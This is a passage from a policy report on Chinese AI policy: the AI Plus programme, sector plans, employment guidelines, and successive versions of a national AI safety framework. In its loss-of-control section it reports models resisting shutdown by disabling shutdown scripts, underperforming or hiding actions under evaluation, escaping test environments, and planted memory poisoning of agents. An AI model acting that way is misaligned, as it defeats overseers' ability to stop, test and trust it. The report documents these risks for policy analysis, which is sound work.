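The target can still be useful without a precise definition. USSC argues that the tight timeline pushes institutions to start AI projects now. But meeting the target is weak evidence of success if officials can choose the definition after seeing the figures.

### Six fields and eight supporting tasks

| Field | What the State Council wants, for example |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific models and datasets; faster movement from research to products |
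| Industry | AI in design, production and supply chains; smart farm machinery; agents in finance, law and transport |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, robots and wearables; assistants and companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | Skills training; virtual teachers; help with diagnosis; care for children and old people |
| Governance | AI in government services, tendering, disaster prevention, public security and environmental monitoring |
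| Global cooperation | Open-source technology; help for developing countries; a central role for the UN |

The eight supporting tasks are items 7 to 14 of the State Council's text. They cover models, data, computing power, the environment for developing applications, open source, skilled people, policy and law, and security. Some are quite specific, such as the item on open source, which encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open projects.

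The NDRC coordinates the programme, and every region and department is supposed to adapt it to its own conditions. In item 10, for example, the State Council asked for national "pilot bases", shared facilities where an industry can test AI before wider use. Four months later the industry ministry and seven other bodies asked for such bases in key manufacturing sectors. In November 2026 the NDRC said it would keep building them in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

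### The sector and provincial plans

The two most detailed sector plans come from the industry ministry (MIIT). It issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) with the CAC, the NDRC and five others. Legal Daily reported that the ministry issued the other plan, for the software industry, on its own on 11 September 2026.

| | Manufacturing | Software |
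|---|---|---|
| Date | Adopted 25 December 2025, published 7 January 2026 | 11 September 2026 |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 |
| Models and agents | 3 to 5 general models in deep use; 1,000 high-level industrial agents | 100 model applications of agent software in key industries |
| Companies | 1,000 benchmark companies; 2 or 3 with global influence | AI programming tools and platforms in use at 20,000 larger software companies |
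| Other | 100 industrial datasets; 500 typical uses | 100 upgrade projects at software companies; at least 5 major open-source projects |

These targets are easier to check than the 70% target because an inspector can count agents and datasets. But they measure output, so a ministry could reach 1,000 industrial agents without showing that any of them made a factory safer or more productive. The manufacturing opinions call for a system of measures to monitor and evaluate use, which might eventually provide that evidence.

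Other ministries have issued plans and guidance for their own sectors. China Daily mentions guidelines from the education and commerce ministries and the National Health Commission. In October 2026 the market regulator issued technical guidance on datasets and large models for the steel industry, and the culture ministry published a list of pilot projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

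Provincial-level governments repeat the national targets and add local ones. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adopts the 90% penetration target for 2030 almost word for word and adds a goal of over 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the intelligent economy. Its aim for safety is more general: a governance system and regulatory framework that are "basically" complete by 2030.

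### What the AI Plus Opinions contain on safety

Item 14, the last of the eight supporting tasks, covers security in two sentences. In the first, the State Council asks for stronger *anquan* in algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. It names three sources of risk: black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow; hallucinations, false output that a model presents as fact; and algorithmic bias. It also asks for forward-looking assessment and for AI applications that are "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy".

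In the second sentence, the State Council asks for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It also combines government guidance with industry self-discipline and calls for tiered, category-based management. Most of this is familiar from the 2021 ethics norms, which already included monitoring, early warning and emergency plans. The three named risks are more concrete than anything in the 2019 principles except bias, but all three are faults in a tool. Item 14 covers, for example, a hospital program that invents a test result.

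Item 13 is mainly about money, including state investment, long-term capital and public purchasing. Its last two sentences concern regulation. The State Council wants to refine laws and ethics codes, advance legislation for the "healthy development of AI", and "optimize" security assessment and the CAC's filing system. "Optimize" could mean either stricter checks or quicker approval.

Several other passages affect safety without being about it:

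- Item 7 calls for assessments of what models can do. Their stated purpose is to improve the models, and the item does not mention looking for dangerous abilities.
- Item 10 calls for better arrangements for trial and error and "fault tolerance" in applying AI. That probably encourages managers to try things, which is useful in an office and riskier in an operating theatre.
- The governance section promotes AI for public security, early warning, national security and the "precise identification of information" online. Here AI is a means of providing *anquan*. If it flags the wrong person or a lawful post, the passage offers no appeal.
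- The sections on consumption and livelihoods promote companionship apps, "emotional consumption" and AI that gives comfort. They contain no warning about dependence or manipulation, although the science section does ask for research on how AI affects human judgement.

The AI Plus Opinions do not mention AI systems that escape human direction or resist being switched off, or that help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They do not require tests of the most capable models before release. They also do not mention privacy by name, though it had its own principle in 2019. Chinese officials knew about these subjects, because the 2023 Initiative covered human control, terrorist misuse and privacy.

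One reading is that the State Council put adoption first and treated safety as an afterthought, since it set percentage targets and dates for adoption but none for safety, and promoted agents and companions without matching safeguards.

The other reading is that the State Council left detailed safety rules to other instruments because a programme for spreading AI is the wrong place for them. Item 13 points to some of these instruments. Chinese authorities have written around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily. The measures of March 2026 require a second, expert ethics review for companion systems that strongly affect people's emotions.

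The sector plans also go further than item 14. In the manufacturing opinions, MIIT and its partners ask for tools to detect deepfakes and to protect models against inputs designed to cause errors. They propose to reduce hallucinations by correcting training data and improving the knowledge bases that models use, and they want guidelines for reporting and sharing information about AI risks. Ministry official Wang Weiwei listed controllable behaviour and full traceability as the software plan's priorities for products, according to Science and Technology Daily's *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发* (2026). National Business Daily reported that the plan also calls for industrial agents with verifiable behaviour and for rules on reviewing agent software before an app store lists it.

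The second reading convincingly explains why the safety items are so short, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole programme, because the other instruments leave gaps and may arrive late. The filing system covers services that can influence the public, and the ethics measures cover research and development. A factory that buys an agent to run its furnaces may fall outside both, though ordinary workplace safety law still applies.

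Timing is the bigger weakness. The manufacturing opinions set a target of 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, but officials are only to "explore" ways to register agents, verify their identities and control what they can access. Three months before the AI ethics measures were final, the same document told companies to put them into practice. As in 2017, the state planned wide deployment while it was still developing ways to check it.

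### Jobs

The State Council returned to employment in more detail. The AI Plus Opinions promote new jobs, skills training and re-employment, but only one sentence deals with employment risk, and translations of it differ. In CSET's version, officials use AI to assess employment risk, whereas in Geopolitechs' version they assess the risk AI poses to employment. Later policy supports the Geopolitechs reading.

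In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was drafting a document on AI's effect on the job market, according to Li (2026), in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. The State Council's General Office issued it on 16 October and published it on 23 October. Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) reproduces the full text, which has 18 points (the "jobs guidelines"). The first four are about creating work, partly by pressing on with AI Plus. The points on displacement are more unusual:

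- AI should go first into jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, officials should manage its scope, intensity and pace cautiously (point 6).
- Companies should explore an "unemployment buffer period", with advance notice and help in finding other work before they introduce AI on a large scale (point 6).
- When officials review AI projects in fields subject to market-access rules, they should assess employment risk at the same time if the project may cause a large shock. In other fields they should do so as conditions allow (point 7).
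- The authorities should run special surveys, monitor job losses and prepare contingency plans (points 16 to 18).

*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes this as a shift from responding to layoffs to limiting them beforehand. It is also the clearest case under AI Plus of the central government asking for slower adoption because of a risk.

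Zhang Ying's legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026) notes that the request does not bind companies, and that the guidelines neither define a large employment shock nor set penalties. Zhang thinks the assessment could become a real checkpoint once detailed rules are in place.

Courts already offer firmer protection. Zhang Ying cites decisions in Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing holding that a company's own choice to introduce AI is not a major change in circumstances that justifies dismissal. The employer has to show that the post has permanently disappeared, that it has tried retraining and transfer, and that it negotiated reasonably. But these rulings protect only people whose posts AI replaces outright. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, the post still exists, and a company can cite performance or reorganisation when it dismisses the other seven.

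Retraining may not close the gap either. According to Zhang Ying, the online retailer JD.com plans to train 700,000 manual workers for other jobs, but robot maintenance is expected to employ only about 10,000. The rest would need other work, and most employers have less money than JD.com to help workers find it.

### Adoption by late 2026 and the plans to 2030

At an NDRC news conference on 3 November 2026 about the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, officials promised to deepen AI Plus throughout the period, according to China Daily. One of them, Wang Ruomeng, said AI was moving from separate pilot projects towards coordinated use across research, production and distribution. Besides the pilot bases, the plans include high-quality datasets, better data labelling and open-source cooperation abroad. The draft five-year plan submitted to the legislature in March was more ambitious about the technology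 itself and proposed exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

Wang Ruomeng also said China had built more than 10,000 advanced-level smart factories, which widely use AI to inspect quality, monitor production and diagnose faults. Without the total number of comparable factories, this figure does not show what share have reached that level. It also includes both factories where AI runs much of the production line and others where it may only check for scratches.

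The volume of use is growing faster than the number of users suggests. National Business Daily reported that by June 2026 Chinese models were processing over 500 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model reads and writes. That is about 355,000 tokens a day for each person in China, far more than people could type or read. Much of this volume presumably comes from programs working through documents, code and their own intermediate steps. The strict estimate of 12% may therefore understate how much work agents already do, even if relatively few people direct them.

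AI is harder to introduce in factories than in office work. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the main obstacles in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of large models. The reliability requirement also works as a safety check, because a manufacturer bears the loss if its AI ruins a batch of steel. It gives much less protection when the harm falls on someone else, such as a user who becomes dependent on a companion app.

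## Loss of control enters Chinese policy, 2024 to 2026

The State Council's AI Plus Opinions of August 2025 treat AI as a tool that may be faulty or biased. Three weeks later, a standards body under the CAC published guidance on a different risk, AI that copies itself and seeks power. This guidance was the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework (the "framework"). The framework's three versions are the clearest record of how loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop, became an official concern in China.

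National Technical Committee 260 (the "standards committee") writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The second version followed on 15 September 2025, as Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, and the third on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

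The CAC guided the work, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0 alongside leading laboratories and universities. Sheehan and Singer (2025) concluded in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework was mostly for domestic use rather than diplomacy, even though the committee also publishes it in English. The committee had launched version 2.0 at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the UN a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards.

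### How the framework sorts risks

The committee sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks lie in the models, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI, whether carelessly or maliciously. Derivative risks are the wider effects on employment, culture, the environment and ethics. Version 2.0 added the third class, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

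If the model behind an agent that pays a company's invoices invents an account number, that is an inherent risk. If a fraudster exploits the agent's access to the company's bank account, that is an application risk. If firms everywhere dismiss their bookkeepers because of such agents, that is a derivative risk.

For each class the committee lists technical countermeasures. It then adds management measures, such as supervised trials, and separate guidance for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. The countermeasures vary a lot in quality. To stop AI from helping terrorists build weapons, version 2.0 advises developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training, which they can do. For flaws that spread from open-source models into products built on them, the committee asked only for stronger assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer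 reasonably found unsatisfying.

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. An invoice agent that drafts payments for one bookkeeper to approve should rank lower than one that pays on its own at thousands of companies. The committee kept these factors in version 3.0 and devoted an appendix to the principles of grading. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media explainer, describes version 3.0 as putting more emphasis than before on matching measures to the level of risk. The committee largely leaves each sector's regulators to adapt the grades to their own field.

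### From a future scenario to reported incidents

The first two versions describe loss of control as something that might happen one day. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares their wording, and the table adds version 3.0 to the comparison.

| Version | What the committee wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | It could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. |
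| 2.0 (2025) | AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of improving itself. Some models have resisted shutdown, hidden what they did or broken out of test environments. |

In version 2.0 the committee also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. It asked for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

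Version 3.0 goes further because it treats part of the problem as something that has already happened. A box in National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes three kinds of behaviour, citing industry reports:

- After users ordered them to shut down, some models carried on with their task by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
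- Some models, trying to raise their test scores, exploited weaknesses in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

The committee concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to control models, interrupt them and trust the results of safety tests. The framework's risk grades depend on knowing what a system can do, so if a model hides an ability during testing, regulators may grade its risk too low and apply measures that are too weak.

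The box does not name any models or companies, but the problem has occurred in a Chinese model as well as American ones. Reuters reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026.

The committee also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement. According to the preface, this "self-accelerating" trend has already appeared, and people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The summary of Thorbecke's (2026) opinion column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, is less firm than the Chinese text, saying only that the framework warns AI "may" show such a trend.

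### Agents, and innovation as the first priority

Much of the new material concerns agents, because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The appendix on managing agents' risks takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices together. The main text identifies four weak points: an agent's identity and permissions, its reasoning and planning, the outside tools it uses, and its memory. For example, an attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory could distort its decisions weeks later.

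The committee also says that an agent with a legitimate goal might decide on its own to attack a computer system that stands in its way. Loss of control therefore appears in all three classes of risk. Disobedient models are an inherent risk, agents that launch attacks are an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk.

In its opening principles, the committee still calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence makes preventing safety risks the framework's starting point and ultimate purpose, and calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks. The committee does not say which aim takes precedence when they conflict. It promises timely action against risks to human survival, alongside tolerance for research and controlled trials in which companies can make mistakes and correct them. Letting companies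 learn from mistakes works when people can reverse the errors, but it is a poor guide to deciding whether to train a model that might escape.

*Anquan* is as broad a term here as in earlier documents. The committee's list of inherent risks includes faulty chips, hidden backdoors, and export controls by "individual countries" that cut off supplies of chips and software. A measure that the US government defends as protecting its own security is therefore a safety risk in the Chinese framework.

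### Legal force and the agent guidelines

The framework is not binding. Wen describes version 3.0 as "not mandatory" but says regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Its influence comes mainly through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, the standards committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

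Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into rules. But the finished standards they mention concern labels on AI-generated content, a subject the CAC was already regulating. Those standards are evidence that China can turn a framework into binding standards, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for loss of control, where nobody yet has reliable tests. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China still urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safeguards.

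The agent guidelines that the CAC and other bodies issued jointly in May 2026 are more specific. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) translates their title as opinions on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents. Reuters reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

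Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy its files, and the agent starts deleting contracts. Under the guidelines, the developer should have built in a way to notice this, step in, prevent further deletions and restore the files. This requirement is more useful than the 2021 ethics norms, which gave people a right to stop an AI system but did not cover undoing its actions.

The duty to "improve" an ability sets no minimum level, a weakness the guidelines share with the 2019 principle on controllability. The guidelines are also only "opinions", although Reuters says they "require" these steps, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer who ignored them.

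Outside safety checks on AI are mostly optional in China. According to Reuters, Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

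Until 2026 the most explicit language came from technical specialists. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also asked governments to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. These terms match two of the framework's three classes ("secondary" is another translation of "derivative"), so the specialists' vocabulary had probably reached the leadership.

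Two months later, the standards committee in turn borrowed from Xi, repeating his sentence about human control almost word for word in version 3.0. A phrase from Xi carries far more weight with Chinese officials than one from a standards committee, and they can now cite him when they ask for money or staff to work on the problem.

Still, risk was only one of Xi's four themes, alongside innovation, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. His concrete promises included 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them, but he made no comparable promise about human control. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about US restrictions.

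The strongest wording appeared on 16 November in an essay signed Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and risks to human survival might even appear.

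This warning is one sentence near the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay's proposals are milder. Qing Yuan wants better tools for detecting risks, room for industry to experiment, and red lines, but does not say what the red lines are. Qing Yuan also wants governments to build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic diplomacy, but it puts off the subject the essay treats as most alarming.

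### Does the warning amount to a change of policy?

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. It adds that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself.

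The essay is less isolated than the first objection suggests. Version 3.0, produced under the CAC's guidance, had already raised self-improvement and risks to human survival, and Qing Yuan repeats the same sentence from Xi's speech that the standards committee used. The translation also matters little, because the committee described self-improvement without using the disputed word. But this time a leading Party journal printed the warning for officials in general, most of whom would never read a technical framework.

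The lack of any call to slow AI development is a better reason for doubt. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, reported the warning without evident hostility, judging by the translation in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. But when Anthropic called for slower development, the newspaper attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in *The Straits Times*.

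China can consistently accept the danger and reject a slowdown as the remedy. If China believes it is behind, a slowdown proposed by an American competitor looks like a way to keep it there. Many Chinese policymakers also seem to think a slowdown is unnecessary, because they see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", in the words of CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On that view, better monitoring and emergency controls should be enough.

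Version 3.0 raises the possibility that AI will develop faster than people can control it. If that happened, officials could detect the problem through monitoring, but they would still need a way to make developers wait. Neither the framework's opening principles nor the *Qiushi* essay proposes a pause or a limit on the pace of development. The official statements therefore show real concern about loss of control, but no willingness to slow development because of it.

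Security officials have a different worry, about American AI. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Fear of a rival's AI can justify building more powerful models at home as easily as it can justify better defences.

### The state of binding law

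China has no general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan dropped it. The legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. This gives regulators a firmer basis for writing rules, but the article does not specify when a developer should stop a system or delay a release.

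Existing binding rules are poorly suited to loss of control. The filing system and the 2023 measures on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public, but a model may break out of its test environment long before its developer offers it to anyone. The ethics review measures of March 2026 are better suited because they cover research, but they have no penalties of their own.

A broader law may still come. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into AI legislation. On 3 November the NDRC promised to speed up such legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported. The NDRC also runs AI Plus, so the agency most responsible for spreading AI now supports faster lawmaking. The NDRC did not commit to any particular rule on loss of control.

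### Xi and Trump in Shenzhen

Human control has also become a subject of talks with the United States. In September 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the result differently.

*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, gives China's account of the meeting. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not record a joint commitment on AI or mention military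 AI.

The American account goes further. Trump said the day after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reported that Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements.

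Only the American side has publicly described a military commitment. China's account does not mention one, but such summaries leave out a great deal, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the commitment would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer examines each target before a strike, or that an officer approves a list of several hundred targets that an AI system has chosen, with a few seconds to look at each.
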